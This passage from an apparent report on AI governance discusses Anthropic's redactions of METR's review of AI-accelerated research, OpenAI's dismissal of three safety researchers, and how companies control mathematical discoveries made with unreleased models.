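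Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive, and publishing them risked showing other companies how to speed up, which would increase the danger METR was studying.

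This is Bostrom's argument about races, and it applies better here than it did to GPT-4's size, because the redacted material apparently explains what makes research faster. The same details would also be very valuable to Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to redact them, so the redactions reveal little about its motives.

The redactions also affected the question of whether the acceleration will continue, on which public policy depends. METR said it had seen no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, though it was not confident about this. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so other researchers cannot test METR's reasoning.

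Access to private documents still revealed details missing from the public ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a best estimate just below two and said more than two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

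The public sentence was consistent with the company's best estimate but left out how close and how uncertain that estimate was. Factor 2 mattered because Anthropic's policy uses it as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the warning threshold.

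### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Evaluators also rely on employees who will explain the documents and point out what is missing. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

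Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or when. He said talking to METR was his job, and he believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

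In its full statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said the investigation uncovered a significant breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the three had published. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Employers commonly keep personnel matters private, and almost any company would object to staff giving outsiders confidential material without permission. But OpenAI has not said what the additional breach was, so the public cannot judge whether it justified the dismissals. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against someone else.

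The three asked OpenAI to keep its commitment to embedded auditors, preserve the ability to monitor models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside ones. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. Their letter, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". Without such rules, a cautious employee will tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator may not know what to ask for.

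### Discoveries made with unreleased models

Companies also control the discoveries made with their unreleased models. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other mathematical results.

Proofs are unusually well suited to closed models because mathematicians can check every step without knowing how the model works. Publishing a proof therefore satisfies much of Merton's norm, but mathematicians still cannot find out how often the model failed, how much people helped it, or whether it could solve their own problems.

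A company with hundreds of results has to decide whether to publish them all at once or pass them gradually to chosen experts. Experts can catch errors, identify the earlier human work a proof depends on, and explain the proof to others. Publishing everything at once could overwhelm the few people qualified to check it. Some results may also need to be delayed for safety. For example, the people who can replace a widely used code should learn of a method for breaking it before thieves do.

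However, the chosen experts get a head start on the follow-up work and the credit for it. Everyone else may spend months on a problem that a company has already solved. The company can time its announcements to suit investors, and experts who hope to receive more results have a reason not to criticise the company, much like evaluators who need continued access. The safety argument justifies very little of this secrecy, because most theorems in pure mathematics are no use to an attacker.

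While experts check the proofs, a company could publish a dated list of the problems it has solved. This would avoid much of the wasted effort, but it would also show competitors which problems current models can solve.
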